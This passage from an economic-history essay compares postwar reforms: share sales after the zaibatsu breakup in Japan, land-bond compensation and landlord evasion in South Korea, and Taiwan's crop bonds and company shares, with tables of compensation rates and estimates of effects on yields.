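Land reform survived the same policy change because it helped fight communism, while breaking up large firms threatened the industrial recovery that the US government now wanted.

### Selling shares to people without savings

A separate committee co-ordinated the share sales, which began in June 1947. Employees of each company had first choice, followed by people living near its offices and factories. The public could then buy at auction or through brokers. The commission would not sell to the zaibatsu families or holding companies, and no buyer could own more than 1 percent of a company.

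By March 1950 the committee had disposed of shares with a paid-in value of ¥4.1 billion, far less than the ¥18.4 billion originally due for sale. Employees and local residents bought 38.5 percent of these shares, and auctions and public offers accounted for 51 percent. For each yen of paid-in capital, employees and local residents paid about ¥1.1 and auction bidders about ¥2.5. The sales involved different companies and dates, but the gap suggests that many employees could resell their shares at a profit.

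Only about 150,000 people bought shares through the employee and local sales. They spent nearly ¥12,000 each on average, more than a month's pay for an industrial worker even in 1950. By contrast, about half the households in the average village received land. Employees had to pay for their shares at once, whereas tenants could pay for their fields out of the harvest. Many companies lent their staff the money. The insurer Tokio Marine allotted each employee 30 to 150 shares and financed the whole purchase.

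These loans also served the managers, who wanted friendly shareholders so they could keep control. Companies could not legally hold their own shares, so many placed them in the names of employees, directors or securities firms. In 1951 the largest registered shareholder of Mitsui Mining was Nomura Securities, with 5.3 percent. Masuo thinks many such holdings really belonged to the issuing companies.

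### Shares become concentrated again

According to Japan's Cabinet Office, individuals owned about 53 percent of Japanese shares in 1945 and about 69 percent in 1949. The true increase was probably smaller, because some of the individuals counted in 1949 were fronts for companies. Masuo's figures for listed shares show that individual ownership began to fall immediately after 1949.

| Registered owner | 1949 | 1950 |
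|---|---|---|
| Individuals and others | 69.1% | 61.3% |
| Securities firms | 12.6% | 11.9% |
| Banks, insurers and other financial institutions | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| Other companies | 5.6% | 11.0% |
| Government | 2.8% | 3.1% |

The antitrust law of 1947 forbade industrial companies to buy shares in other companies and limited large financial firms to owning 5 percent of any one company. But after the state cancelled the compensation it owed industry for war losses, companies were issuing large numbers of new shares to repair their finances. In October 1948 Japan's Fair Trade Commission, which enforced the law, told SCAP that the market had to absorb ¥85 billion of securities and that households could not afford them. In June 1949 the government relaxed the law to let industrial companies buy shares in firms that did not compete with them, provided the purchase did not restrict competition.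 It relaxed it further in 1953.

Companies then moved shares from nominees to "stable shareholders", meaning banks and other companies that would not sell to an outsider. The companies rebuilt business groups by owning stakes in one another, with the banks at the centre. The successors of the Mitsui and Mitsubishi trading companies, more than 50 firms by 1950, also merged back together.

Different resale rules explain part of the contrast with farmland. The state controlled every resale of land bought in the reform, but the share rules covered only the first sale. Employees could resell their shares the next day, and the antitrust law was the main barrier to other companies buying them. When the government relaxed that law, the proportion of all shares held by other companies nearly doubled within a year.

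Tighter rules on resale would not have been enough to keep shares in households' hands. Managers were already evading the limits on corporate ownership before 1949. Land controls were harder to evade because neighbours could see who was farming a field. Companies can also issue new shares, which dilutes existing owners in a way that has no equivalent in land. If households own all 100 shares in a company and it sells 50 new ones to a bank, their stake falls to two-thirds even if no household sells. To keep their stake constant, households would have had to buy most of the new shares with savings they did not have, or the state would have had to buy shares on their behalf. A ban on corporate buyers would have left companies short of capital, a more serious problem in 1949 than the small farms that the land controls preserved.

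Most of the shares did not return to their former owners. SCAP cancelled the families' special status in July 1951, and at least one zaibatsu head, Ōkura Kishichirō, regained a hotel and golf resort when its employees sold him their shares. Descendants of the founders later held senior posts in several companies, but Ericson finds no restoration of family control. He estimates that the levy cut the average wealth of the designated family members from 308 times that of people too poor to pay it to 47 times, assuming that those people had ¥50,000 each. The wide share ownership meant to replace family control began to shrink within a year of its peak, though households that sold their shares were paid for them.

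## South Korea pays in land bonds, 1945–1963

In South Korea, land reached tenants by three routes. The American occupation sold them land that had belonged to Japanese owners, the new Korean government bought out Korean landlords and resold their fields, and many landlords sold to their tenants before the government could act. At the end of 1945 tenants worked about 65 percent of the farmland, usually for a rent of half the crop or more. By the end of 1951 they worked perhaps 8 percent. The government paid landlords with bonds tied to the price of rice, which should have protected them from inflation, but most bondholders still recovered less than a third of what their land had been worth.

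### The Americans sell Japanese land

Korea had been a Japanese colony since 1910. When Japanese rule ended in August 1945, Soviet troops occupied the north of the country and American troops the south. The American military government capped rents at a third of the harvest in October and took over all Japanese property in December. It now owned about 282,000 hectares of farmland, 13 percent of the total, and rented it out through a firm called the New Korea Company. (Korean records measure land in chungbo, which are almost exactly hectares.)

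In 1946 the authorities in the North took land from its owners without payment and gave it to farmers for free. Tenancy disputes had risen from 15 in 1920 to 31,799 in 1937, according to Shin's *Land Reform in Korea, 1950*, and in the spring of 1946 southern farmers demanded land and some tenants turned to radical movements. An American survey found that 77 percent of people in the South favoured socialism or communism. The landlords' party, the Korean Democratic Party, had opposed confiscation, but that September it accepted a reform in which the state would pay owners and charge farmers for the land (Park 2013, *Land Reform in Korea*).

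American officials had already proposed a "Homestead Act" in February 1946. Tenants would have kept their land in return for a quarter of the crop for 15 years, but Korean officials preferred to wait for a government of their own. A joint bill of 1947 would have bought out Korean landlords at three times the annual yield, but the interim legislature shelved it. On 22 March 1948, seven weeks before a general election, the military government went ahead with reform of only the formerly Japanese-owned land.

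Tenants could buy up to two hectares for three times a year's yield, paying 20 percent of a yield each year for 15 years without interest. At a 10 percent interest rate, those payments were worth only about one and a half years' yield in 1948. Some 554,000 tenants bought about 245,000 hectares, more than 90 percent of the land on offer. The sale went smoothly partly because the Japanese owners, who received nothing for the land, were no longer there to resist it.

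Kim's *Land reform in South Korea under the U.S. military occupation, 1945–1948* (2016) argues that the Americans wanted both to stop communism and to prepare the South for democracy. It identifies Korean conservatives as a main reason the Americans sold only part of the tenanted land, and says the sale gave the next government a model for plot sizes, prices and payment schedules.

### The National Assembly sets the price

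The Republic of Korea, founded in August 1948, committed itself to land reform in its constitution. Left-wing groups wanted to take land without payment and give it away, while centrists wanted to pay the landlords but charge farmers nothing (SaKong and Koh 2010). The government and the Assembly agreed that farmers should pay, but disagreed on how much. The table shows each proposal as a percentage of an average year's yield.

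| Date | Proposal | Paid to landlords | Paid by farmers | Landlords' payment period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1948 | Agriculture ministry | 150% | 120% | 10 years |
| Early 1949 | Government planning office | 200% | 200% | 10 years |
| March 1949 | Assembly's Industry Committee | 300% | 300% | 10 years |
| April 1949 | Bill passed by the Assembly | 150% | 125% | 5 years |
| January 1950 | Assembly's Industry Committee | 240% | 240% | 8 years |
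| March 1950 | Final law | 150% | 150% | 5 years |

The Korean Democratic Party had the most influence in the Industry Committee, which twice proposed a high price for the land. Each time the full Assembly cut it to 150 percent, the first time by 80 votes to 3. The government objected to the April 1949 bill because it could not afford to pay landlords more than it collected from farmers. The final law solved this by raising the price farmers paid.

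Land had usually sold for about three times its yearly yield, according to Hong and Kim in *Tenancy, Land Redistribution, and Economic Growth*, so the law offered landlords about half the usual price. Landlords were in a weak position to refuse because many had co-operated with the Japanese, and farmers, who made up about 70 percent of the population, could now vote. External pressure worked differently than in Japan, where MacArthur's headquarters had approved the bill. The North's reform and the American land sale made it hard for South Korean politicians to do nothing, but the Assembly chose the price.

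### Landlords sell first

The landlords did win time, since more than four years passed between the American rent cap and the final law. A forced sale was clearly coming. A survey in June 1949 found tenants working 0.83 million hectares, down from 1.47 million in December 1945, mostly because landlords had sold land to their tenants.

The Assembly tried to ban such sales in 1949, but it set the ban to take effect on the day the Assembly passed it instead of the day the government promulgated it. The government treated the ban as unenforceable because of this error, and the Assembly did not correct the date until February 1950. Japan's law had avoided the problem by letting officials base their decisions on who owned each field in November 1945.

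Shin calculates that the official programme, including the Japanese land, transferred 577,000 hectares, or 39.3 percent of the land tenanted in 1945. A later count by the farm co-operatives, which leaves out land lost in the Korean War, gives 32.5 percent. Private sales transferred more, usually estimated at 714,000 hectares, or 49 percent, which would leave 11 percent still tenanted in 1951.

The estimate for private sales is less reliable than it looks. Hong and Kim point out that researchers estimated how much tenancy remained in 1951 by extending a straight line back from surveys in 1962 and 1969. The researchers then assumed that landlords had sold whatever land the state had not distributed. The 1949 survey does support a large figure, although some landlords may have reported farming land that they were renting out.

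Accounts also differ on the price of these private sales. Shin writes that landlords charged more than the later legal price, while Park writes that they sold at close to bargain prices. Hong and Kim put private prices at or slightly above the legal price, which is compatible with both accounts, since even the legal price was only about half the land's usual value. Private buyers had to pay in full within three months, or two years at most, whereas the state gave its buyers five years. A landlord who sold for cash at the legal price received more than almost any bondholder later got. Few landlords would have sold so cheaply without the threat of reform, so it makes sense to count these sales among the reform's effects.

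### Exemptions and land committees

The law covered all land whose owner did not farm it, plus any holding above a three-hectare ceiling. It exempted orchards, mulberry fields, newly reclaimed land, land that schools and religious bodies farmed themselves, and up to 0.2 hectares for the care of each ancestral tomb. Landlords signed fields over to school foundations or registered them as land for the upkeep of graves that did not exist.

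Schools whose land the state bought got far better terms than landlords. A special act of 1951 set the price of their land at three times its yearly yield, in principle its full usual value, though they could spend half of the money only on state property. The act covered any foundation licensed by 30 April 1950, so a landlord who had set one up by then could keep his standing as the founder of a school and sit on its board. The number of private universities rose from 10 in 1943 to 49 in 1953, although demand for education was growing anyway.

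Land committees at each level of government decided disputed cases. An owner who had given up farming could postpone the sale by persuading the committee that he meant to return to it. Shin describes the members as influential local men and blames them for much of the evasion. But Whang (1982), in *Administration of Land Reform in Korea*, credits the committees with gathering accurate local information and giving villagers a say, even though the state's programmes redistributed only 19 percent of all farmland.

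Both descriptions could be accurate. Committee members knew who farmed which field, but landlords and farmers held equal numbers of civilian seats, whereas in Japan tenants had half the seats and needed only one ally. The government had a fairly reliable cadastre from a Japanese survey of 1910–1918 and had counted every farm household in 1949, but it bought about 332,000 hectares from Korean owners, 63 percent of what it had expected. The state was therefore weakest where officials had to overrule important people in their own villages.

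### What the bonds were worth

The government began distributing land on 10 April 1950, before North Korea invaded on 25 June, so the war did not start the reform, though it may have sped it up. The Special Operations Research Office's *Agrarian Reform Activities in the Republic of Korea* (1964), a study for the US Army, holds instead that only the war made the government act. Fighting twice interrupted the work on compensation, and landlords received no payments until early 1951.

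The state issued each land bond for an amount of grain equal to 150 percent of a year's yield, and was to pay a fifth of that amount each year in cash at the official grain price. Owners due less than 75 suk of rice, or about 11 tonnes, lost nothing, but the state reduced larger claims by rates that rose in steps from 3 percent to 47 percent. If each rate applied only to the part of the claim within its step, an owner due 1,000 suk lost 13 percent and one due 10,000 suk lost 32 percent.

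Shin gives the record of payments.

| Year due | Due (million won) | Paid by 1954 (million won) | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 319 | 302 | 95% |
| 1951 | 1,266 | 1,242 | 98% |
| 1952 | 3,886 | 2,620 | 67% |
| 1953 | 3,886 | 91 | 2% |
| 1954 | 5,972 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 15,327 | 4,256 | 28% |

The total slightly overstates the default. Each instalment stood for the same amount of rice, but the later ones were far larger in won because prices had risen. Measured in rice, the state had paid about half of what it owed by 1954. It was short of money because farmers were behind with their own payments, and it also held back cash because it feared feeding inflation. By 1963 it had paid 97 percent.

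Wholesale prices in Seoul rose about 26-fold between 1950 and 1953, so a bond that paid fixed sums of money would have become almost worthless. Linking the bonds to rice preserved part of their value, but the state paid at an official grain price well below the market price, and when it paid late, it used old prices. Park reports that the state owed landlords 11.8 million suk of rice. The cash they received was worth 5.2 million suk at official prices and only 3 million at market prices, about a quarter of what they were owed.

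Most landlords sold their bonds early to brokers, for 30 to 60 percent of their value, according to Shin. The table below shows the effective compensation rates based on these figures, assuming that the land's market value was three years' yield and the real interest rate was 10 percent.

| Case | Effective compensation rate |
|---|---|
| All five payments on time and at market prices | 0.38 |
| Bond sold at once for 60% of face value | 0.30 |
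| Bond sold at once for 30% of face value | 0.15 |
| Bond held until the state paid, with an average wait of five years | 0.08 |

If brokers calculated a bond's value at the official grain price, the two middle figures fall to 0.17 and 0.09. The sliding scale lowers all the figures for large owners. A range of 0.1 to 0.3 therefore covers most bondholders and includes Park's own estimate of between a sixth and a quarter. Using the depressed prices of the late 1940s as the market value would double these rates, but those prices were low partly because people expected the reform.

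Korean landlords probably did better than most landlords in Japan, who received about 0.05, but not all the money they lost went to their tenants. Farmers paid the state 3.6 billion won for land bought from Korean owners, while the state paid those owners 2.1 billion (both in the currency introduced in 1962). The state collected in rice, paid in cash at official prices, and spent much of the difference on administration, irrigation and other farm investment.

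### Few landlords become industrialists

The government wanted landlords to move their wealth from land into industry. The military government had handed it the factories, mines and other firms that Japanese owners had left behind. In 1948 American officials valued these firms at 217 billion won, about 11 times the value of the New Korea Company. Landlords had priority as buyers and could pay with bonds at full face value. The finance minister had to guarantee cheap loans to those who wanted to invest.

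Most claims were far too small to buy a factory. Of some 170,000 landlords, 82 percent were owed less than 50 suk of rice, about seven tonnes. Many had lived on rents and now had to live on the bonds. Only about 3,400 had claims large enough for the government to consider them for a change of occupation. Of these, 181 applied and 20 succeeded.

Landlords needed experience as well as money to succeed in industry. Five large landlords in the city of Jeonju took over a textile mill, each putting in two-thirds of his land bonds. They knew nothing about running a mill, and learned only after taking it over that they also needed cash to reopen it. Within a year they had handed it to another company. A survey of 418 large landlords in the south-west found that 47 had become industrialists.

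The bonds did end up in industry. Buyers of state property paid with 54 percent of the bonds that had been issued as ordinary compensation, and bonds covered 43 percent of the price of the companies sold. But many buyers were businessmen who had bought the bonds cheaply, so the scheme moved wealth to them from landlords who needed cash immediately. Someone who paid a broker 30 won for a bond with a face value of 100 won could put it toward a factory at its full face value, a 70 percent discount. The head of the Doosan group paid for a brewery partly with bonds bought at that price. Shin adds that some of these buyers had political connections and that the state sold them its factories cheaply.

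### Payments heavier than rent

Farmers owed the state 30 percent of an average yield each year for five years, even after a bad harvest. Shin calculates that a farmer with one hectare also paid 23 percent of his harvest in land income tax and about 10 percent in wartime levies. The total of 63 percent was more than the old rent. The war would have brought heavy taxes even without the reform, so only the 30 percent was the price of the land. Those payments ended once the farmer had paid for the land in full.

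By the end of 1954 farmers were behind on 43 percent of what they owed, but by 1963 they had paid about 99 percent. The law forbade them to sell or mortgage the land until they had finished paying, and it banned renting altogether. Many sold anyway, and in 1959 the government estimated that about 450,000 households were farming land that the original recipient had sold without permission. In 1961 the National Assembly let these households register the land.

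The figures for farm households show a much smaller change than the Special Operations Research Office described in 1964, when it concluded that large holdings were forming again and that many small farmers had become tenants again.

| Year | Own all their land | Own part and rent part | Rent all their land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 14% | 36% | 50% |
| 1951 | 81% | 15% | 4% |
| 1960 | 74% | 20% | 7% |
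| 1970 | 67% | 24% | 10% |
| 1980 | 56% | 40% | 5% |

Farmers began to rent fields again despite the ban, but mostly to add to land they already owned. Judged after 25 years, the reform was durable, although some owners in 1975 were neither the people who had received land in 1950 nor their children.

### Harvests and schools

The reform did not raise output quickly. Landlords had supplied seed, fertiliser and tools worth perhaps 20 percent of the yearly harvest, and the new owners could not afford to replace these supplies. Shin finds no increase in farm productivity until 1958.

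Kim and Lee (2025), in *Land Reform, Agricultural Productivity, and Human Capital Accumulation*, compared 125 counties to find the reform's longer-term effects. They reasoned that the reform had changed the most in counties where tenants farmed the largest share of land in the late 1930s. After controlling for each county's earlier yields, population growth and province, they found that rice yields grew about 5 percentage points more between 1933 and 1960 where the tenant share had been 10 percentage points higher. Hong and Kim found a similar effect using different data for 1940 and 1960. In their study, output was 0.5 percent higher for each additional percentage point of land that passed to owner-farmers.

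To explain this, Kim and Lee built a model in which a tenant keeps half of what he grows, and so works and invests less than an owner would. In the model, ending tenancy raises productivity by 9 percent, even though the land ceiling stops the best farmers from expanding. But the same reform would have lowered productivity if tenants had kept 80 percent of the crop.

The model assumes that sharing the crop weakens effort, so its results cannot prove that this happened. The county comparison is better evidence, but it covers a period that included a war and state spending on irrigation, either of which may have affected former tenant areas more than others. It also measures the whole shift away from tenancy, including private sales as well as the official programme.

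The evidence on schooling is weaker. Where the tenant share of paddy land was 10 points higher, primary enrolment rose by about one percentage point more between 1938 and 1955, a result significant only at the 10 percent level. For secondary schools, Kim and Lee's regression also implies about one point, although their text puts the effect at 0.20 to 0.26. Both effects are small compared with the national rise in enrolment, from 22 to 61 percent in primary schools and from 2 to 23 percent in secondary schools. The government was making primary school compulsory in the same years, which probably explains far more of the rise than land reform did.

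## Taiwan pays in crop bonds and company shares, 1949–1953

Taiwan's officials had seen inflation ruin the compensation of Japan's landlords, so when they bought private farmland in 1953, they paid landlords with bonds that kept pace with crop prices and with shares in four state companies. The government had already capped rents in 1949 and begun selling formerly Japanese public land in 1951. Together, the sales of public and private land transferred 215,000 hectares, or 24 percent of the island's farmland, according to Kim and Wang's *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961* (2024). In the median township, the share of households owning all the land they farmed rose from 32 percent in 1950 to 64 percent in 1961.

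Taiwan was a Japanese colony from 1895 until 1945, when the Republic of China took it over. In 1949 the ruling Nationalist party, the Kuomintang, lost the civil war on the mainland and retreated to the island. Its leaders believed they had lost largely because peasants had turned to the Communists, who promised them land.

### Three steps

In a 1948 survey, rents averaged 56.8 percent of the yield. Chen Cheng, who became governor in January 1949, capped them at 37.5 percent of a standard yield set for each of 26 grades of land. On a hectare with a standard yield of four tonnes of unhusked rice, a typical rent fell from about 2.3 tonnes to 1.5. Most earlier leases were oral, but by the end of 1949 some 302,000 households had signed written leases of at least six years, covering 248,000 hectares. Liao and Chu (2015), in *A Middle-of-the-Road Land Reform*, describe how Chen acted while the provincial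 assembly, where most members came from landlord families, was out of session. He warned its members that the Communists would treat landlords far worse.

In the second step, which began in 1951, the government sold public land to the tenants farming it, for 2.5 times its yearly yield, payable over ten years. The state had taken this land from Japanese owners without compensation. Public land made up about a fifth of the island's farmland, and much of it had belonged to sugar companies, the four largest of which the government merged into the Taiwan Sugar Company, as the Hoover Institution recounts. Wolf Ladejinsky, who had worked on Japan's reform, wrote to President Chiang Kai-shek urging him to include the sugar company's land. By 1958 about 140,000 households had bought an average of half a hectare each.

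The law of January 1953 extended the sales to private land. An individual landlord could keep about three hectares of medium-grade rented paddy, or six of dry land. The state bought his other rented land and sold it to the tenants farming it at the same price. In this way 195,000 households received 139,000 hectares.

Buyers could not resell their land until they had paid for it, which normally took ten years. After that, they could sell only to people who would farm it or use it for industry. Liao and Chu show that these limits soon weakened. Farmers near growing towns were already selling plots privately, and at the end of 1954 the legislature added building to the permitted uses. In August 1955 the provincial government issued rules for paying early, so a farmer with enough cash no longer had to wait ten years to sell.

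### A register of plots and a survey of owners

The colonial government had surveyed the island's land between 1898 and 1905, and Chen's officials used its records of plot areas and grades to set rents within months. But the records were organised by plot, so they did not show how much land each person owned across different districts, which officials had to know to enforce a land ceiling. In January 1951 officials in two southern counties began listing all of each owner's plots under one name, and by the end of March 1952 the whole island had been covered. The law later relied on ownership as recorded on 1 April 1952, much as Japan had relied on the facts as they stood in November 1945.

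The US-funded Joint Commission on Rural Reconstruction, which had three Chinese commissioners and two American ones, supervised the survey and helped to fund and run the reform. Wen's *Land Reform in Taiwan* traces the commission to the China Aid Act of 1948. It moved from the mainland to Taiwan in August 1949. American pressure was less direct than in Japan, and Liao and Chu know of no document showing that Washington intervened in the reform beyond the commission's work. Fear of the Communists across the strait did more than American pressure to make Chiang and Chen act.

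The survey found 246,000 hectares of rented private farmland. Individuals owned 110,000 hectares and joint owners held 118,000, often because several relatives had inherited a field together. Temples, ancestral trusts and other bodies owned the rest. Dividing the joint land on paper into each person's share would have taken a lot of work, so officials only noted the shares on index cards. This later made it hard to treat a person with a small share as a small landlord.

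### The landlords bargain

In the standard account, the Kuomintang could take land because it had no obligations to the landlords. Chiang and colleagues write that the exiled government had no close ties to Taiwan's landed elite and so met little domestic resistance. Resisting the government was also dangerous. On 28 February 1947, Nationalist troops fired into a crowd, setting off a revolt across the island. Reinforcements from the mainland then killed thousands, about 10,000 by one estimate from the time. Martial law lasted until 1987, and under a 1950 regulation people could go to prison for failing to report a suspected Communist.

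Liao and Chu agree that the landlords suffered in these years but deny that they were powerless. The provincial government had about ten times as many officials as the central government, and Taiwanese politicians held several senior provincial posts. In January 1950 the landlords' allies forced Chiang to replace two heads of provincial departments, after the assembly suspended its session in protest. Chiang badly needed American support, and American officials were asking whether he gave the Taiwanese enough power.

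In 1952 the assembly used similar methods against the land bill. It asked county and city councils for their views, and of the 15 that replied, only one supported the bill without conditions. The assembly then proposed its own version. The table gives the main proposals, with areas converted from the local unit, the chia (0.97 hectares).

| Date | Proposal | Paddy an individual landlord could keep | Land the state would take |
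|---|---|---|---|
| June 1952 | Provincial government | 1.9 ha, residents only | 204,000 ha |
| August 1952 | Provincial assembly | 1.9 ha, with looser grading | at most 87,000 ha |
| November 1952 | Cabinet | 2.9 ha, absentees included | 175,000 ha |
| January 1953 | Final law, as carried out | 2.9 ha, absentees included | 139,000 ha |

Chen, by then prime minister, told ministers that the aim was to give tenants land, not to bring the landlords down. His cabinet made the largest concession by raising the limit to 2.9 hectares and extending it to absentees, which cut the number of individual landlords affected from more than 20,000 households to 7,750. Exemptions for temples and ancestral trusts, and generous decisions by local officials, further reduced the area affected.

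The landlords lost on other points. The assembly had asked for a price of three yields and 6 percent interest, but the law set 2.5 yields and 4 percent. It had also asked the government to exempt jointly owned land and recognise gifts to relatives. In January 1953 Chiang personally decided that the state would take nearly all jointly owned rented land, as well as land transferred within families after 1 April 1952. The legislature then passed the law in two days.

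Both accounts explain part of what happened. A government that owed its power to the landlords would probably have dropped the bill. The finance ministry came close to proposing that when it suggested a limit of nearly four hectares. But the government needed Taiwanese officials to run the province, so it could not ignore them. Landlords failed to raise the price in both South Korea and Taiwan, but South Korea's landlords gained time and Taiwan's kept much more of their land.

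### Small owners lose more than large ones

The concessions mostly helped individual owners, who were generally richer and better represented than joint owners. The state took about 30 percent of the land that individual owners rented out and about 80 percent of the land that joint owners did. Kim and Wang count about 87,000 joint owners who lost a total of nearly 97,000 hectares. They lost an average of 1.1 hectares each, well below the 2.9 hectares that an individual landlord could keep.

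Of 55 petitions to the legislature from landlords and local councils, 38 concerned joint land. The government answered that the shares were tiny, that some owners did not know where their fields were, and that shared ownership caused endless disputes. It also needed the joint land to redistribute a respectable total, because it had let individual landlords keep so much. Chiang allowed an exception for old people, widows, orphans and disabled people who lived on the rent, and later rules widened it slightly.

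The other large exemption covered rented fields in areas already under city plans. Taiwanese officials visiting Japan in 1952 had learned that some tenants there resold fields in planned urban areas for dozens of times what they had paid, and the exemption was meant to avoid this. Provincial officials interpreted it broadly. In the port city of Kaohsiung, the exempt area grew from 174 to 861 hectares, of which one family's company owned 124. The exempt area across the island reached about 13,600 hectares. Liao and Chu suggest that some landlords may have gained more from the later rise in urban land prices than they lost in the countryside.

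### The price of one hectare

Consider a hectare with a standard yield of four tonnes of rice. The price of 2.5 yields was ten tonnes, of which the landlord received seven in bonds and three in company shares. The bonds ran for ten years in 20 half-yearly instalments at 4 percent interest. If the instalments were equal, each was:

7 × 0.02 / (1 − 1.02⁻²⁰) = 0.43 tonnes

The landlord collected 0.86 tonnes a year, compared with 1.5 tonnes of rent under the cap. The tenant's payments covered the full ten-tonne price and came to about 1.22 tonnes a year, also less than his rent.

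The state kept the part of the farmers' payments that corresponded to the company shares. *Observations on the Payment of the Land Purchase Price* (1954), in the government magazine Taiwan Review, put this at 40 million kilograms of rice a year and suggested using it to pay bondholders when farmers fell behind. South Korea's government had spent much of its surplus on other things. Farmers in Taiwan also paid more promptly than those in South Korea. By the end of August 1953 they had paid 98 percent of the first instalment, not counting payments that officials had postponed because of crop failures. A farmer who lost more than half his crop could postpone the whole instalment, but one more than four months late without permission could lose the land. Taiwan Review's *Land Reform* (1963) reports that farmers celebrated their final payments in Taipei on 1 May 1963.

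The bonds paid 4 percent interest, well below market rates. Chiang and colleagues put the average real interest rate between 1953 and 1958 at about 12 percent for bank loans and 27 percent for informal ones. Discounted at 12 percent, the seven tonnes in bonds were worth 5.0 tonnes in 1953, and at 27 percent only 3.1.

Landlords' sales to their tenants give a second estimate of the package's value. In May 1953 Chen told the cabinet he had heard that some landlords were selling for as little as 1.5 yields in cash. They evidently thought the state's bonds and shares, officially worth 2.5 yields, were worth no more than that. At the interest rates above, the package also comes to 1.5 yields, either with the bonds discounted at 12 percent and the shares valued at a third of face value, or with the bonds discounted at 27 percent and the shares valued at full face value.

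The market value of the land is harder to establish, because no good record of 1953 prices survives. Chiang and colleagues start from a 1927 price of 6.6 yields and add 19 percent, because harvests had grown after the years used to set the official yield. Another method values the land by the rent it earned before the cap. At 12 percent interest, a yearly rent of 56.8 percent of the yield is worth 4.7 yields, before land tax. The table divides the landlord's 1.5 yields by each estimate.

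| Basis for the land's value | Value in yields | Effective compensation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Price in 1927, adjusted for larger harvests | 7.9 | 0.19 |
| Rent in 1948, valued at 12% interest | 4.7 | 0.32 |
| Price the assembly asked for in 1952 | 3.0 | 0.50 |

The last figure is too high because the coming reform had already lowered what landlords could ask. The 1927 price was about 25 years old. The best estimate is therefore a rate of about 0.3, compared with about 0.05 for most landlords in Japan and 0.1 to 0.3 for most bondholders in South Korea.

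### What happened to the shares

The four companies were Taiwan Cement, Taiwan Paper and Pulp, Taiwan Industrial and Mining, and Taiwan Agricultural and Forestry Development. Scholars disagree about whether the government issued the shares above or below their true worth. Kim and Wang say both the shares and the bonds were undervalued. Chiang and colleagues write that the government overvalued both, and that ordinary holders had trouble selling them because Taiwan had no public market for either.

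For the bonds, Chiang and colleagues are right, since the interest was far below market rates.

Whether the shares were overvalued depended on the company and on how long the owner could wait to sell. Liao and Chu found that in November 1952 the cabinet decided to value the companies' assets low, so that landlords would trust the shares. Chen said landlords ought to get a bargain. But this was only an intention, and in May 1953 he was still discussing discounts in case nobody wanted to buy at the official valuation. A landlord who needed money that year had to accept whatever a private buyer offered, which could be far below face value even if the company was sound. For him the shares were overvalued, though they could still be a bargain for a buyer who chose the right company and kept them.

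Taiwan Cement shares turned out to be a good investment. Taiwan Review's *Free Enterprise For Prosperity* (1964) reports that the company's output had more than doubled since 1953, that its shares sold for twice their face value and that its yearly dividends were close to 25 percent. Someone who bought shares at half face value in 1953 would have quadrupled their money by 1964, before counting dividends or inflation. The government owned the magazine, which was praising the government's own policy, so its account calls for some caution.

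The magazine had less reason to exaggerate the other companies' difficulties. Industrial and Mining had 51 plants and mines when it left state ownership and nine in 1963. Agricultural and Forestry split into several firms. Paper and Pulp gave up three of its five plants and nearly collapsed. The magazine blames a Communist agent in the company's management, who supposedly hired too many people and paid too much for raw materials, but ordinary bad management would have looked much the same.

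Small owners had good reason to sell their shares early. On land like that in the example, the average joint owner received shares worth 3.3 tonnes of rice, and his income from the land fell by more than 40 percent even if the state paid his bonds on time. Kim and Wang write that members of the local elite soon acquired the shares. They also cite Hong (2021), who found that the companies' boards after 1954 were dominated by families prominent before the war, rather than by landlords who had received shares for their land. The magazine describes Taiwan Cement's shareholders in 1964 as mostly former landlords. Both can be true because a few large shareholders can control a company with thousands of small ones. Taiwan Cement's general manager, Koo Chen-fu, was also chairman of the stock exchange on which its shares traded.

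The shares were supposed to turn landlords into industrialists. *Land Reform* claims that most former landlords became merchants or industrialists, but its evidence is one man from Tainan who sold 30 hectares, opened a shop, and said he earned more from textiles than he had from land. The make-up of the four companies' boards suggests that few landlords who received shares came to run the companies, much as few South Korean landlords became factory owners.

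### Public land and private land had different effects

Average rice yields rose by about 40 percent between 1950 and 1961, and many historians have credited land reform with much of the increase. Kim and Wang tested this claim using about 250 townships, measuring the effects of public and private land sales separately.

For public land, they used the share of each township's land that Japanese owners had held in 1941 to predict how much the state would later sell. They found no sign that townships with more Japanese land had been growing differently before the reform. The state sold 8 percent of the land in the average township, which raised yields by about 6 percent, at most a sixth of the total increase.

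The gain probably came from a change of crop. The sugar companies had used advance payments to tie farmers to growing cane, which takes 18 months to mature. Once farmers owned the land, many planted a second rice crop instead. In Hualien county, only 6 percent of the sugar company's former land still grew cane in 1953. Kim and Wang could not measure this change directly because no usable township records of sugar growing survive. However, the area under a second rice crop grew where the state had sold more public land.

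For the private purchase, they compared townships with more land in holdings just above the three-hectare limit to those with more land just below it, and found no effect on rice yields. But the limit did not protect joint owners, who supplied about 70 percent of the purchased land, so the comparison may show more about the land of individual landlords than about the purchase as a whole.

Kim and Wang think the private purchase left farms too small to be viable. They estimate that it cut the median farm in the average township by 0.3 hectares, from about half a hectare. That estimate is hard to accept in full, because the law sold fields to the tenants already working them and gave no direct reason to divide a farm. *Land Reform* reports that the average farm shrank from 1.3 to about 1.15 hectares between 1949 and 1960, while the number of farm families grew by 24 percent. Kim and Wang also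 calculate that a farm of 0.2 hectares could not feed one adult, but they use the calorie content of cooked rice for harvested grain, which has well over twice as many calories per kilogram.

The form of rent is a simpler explanation. Kim and Lee's model of the Korean reform assumes that a tenant who gives up half of every extra sack works less hard than an owner. Taiwanese tenants usually owed a fixed quantity of rice, so they already kept anything they grew beyond that. The rent cap and the change of ownership made them richer and more secure but did not change the reward for growing an extra sack.

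The private purchase seems to have affected what work people did. In townships where it transferred more land, more women moved from farming into manufacturing, especially textiles. Public land sales instead kept people in farming. Neither change explains Taiwan's industrial growth, because the share of workers in industry rose by only about one percentage point in the average township during the 1950s.

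Most of the growth in rice yields probably came from better inputs. Farmers used 0.24 tonnes of chemical fertiliser per hectare in 1950 and 0.44 tonnes in 1961, much of it paid for with American aid. A new rice variety introduced in 1956 yielded 10 to 20 percent more in field trials. The Joint Commission helped pay for the fertiliser and for teaching farmers to grow the new varieties, so American aid may have raised harvests more through this work than through land reform.

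## Ireland pays the full price, 1903–1938

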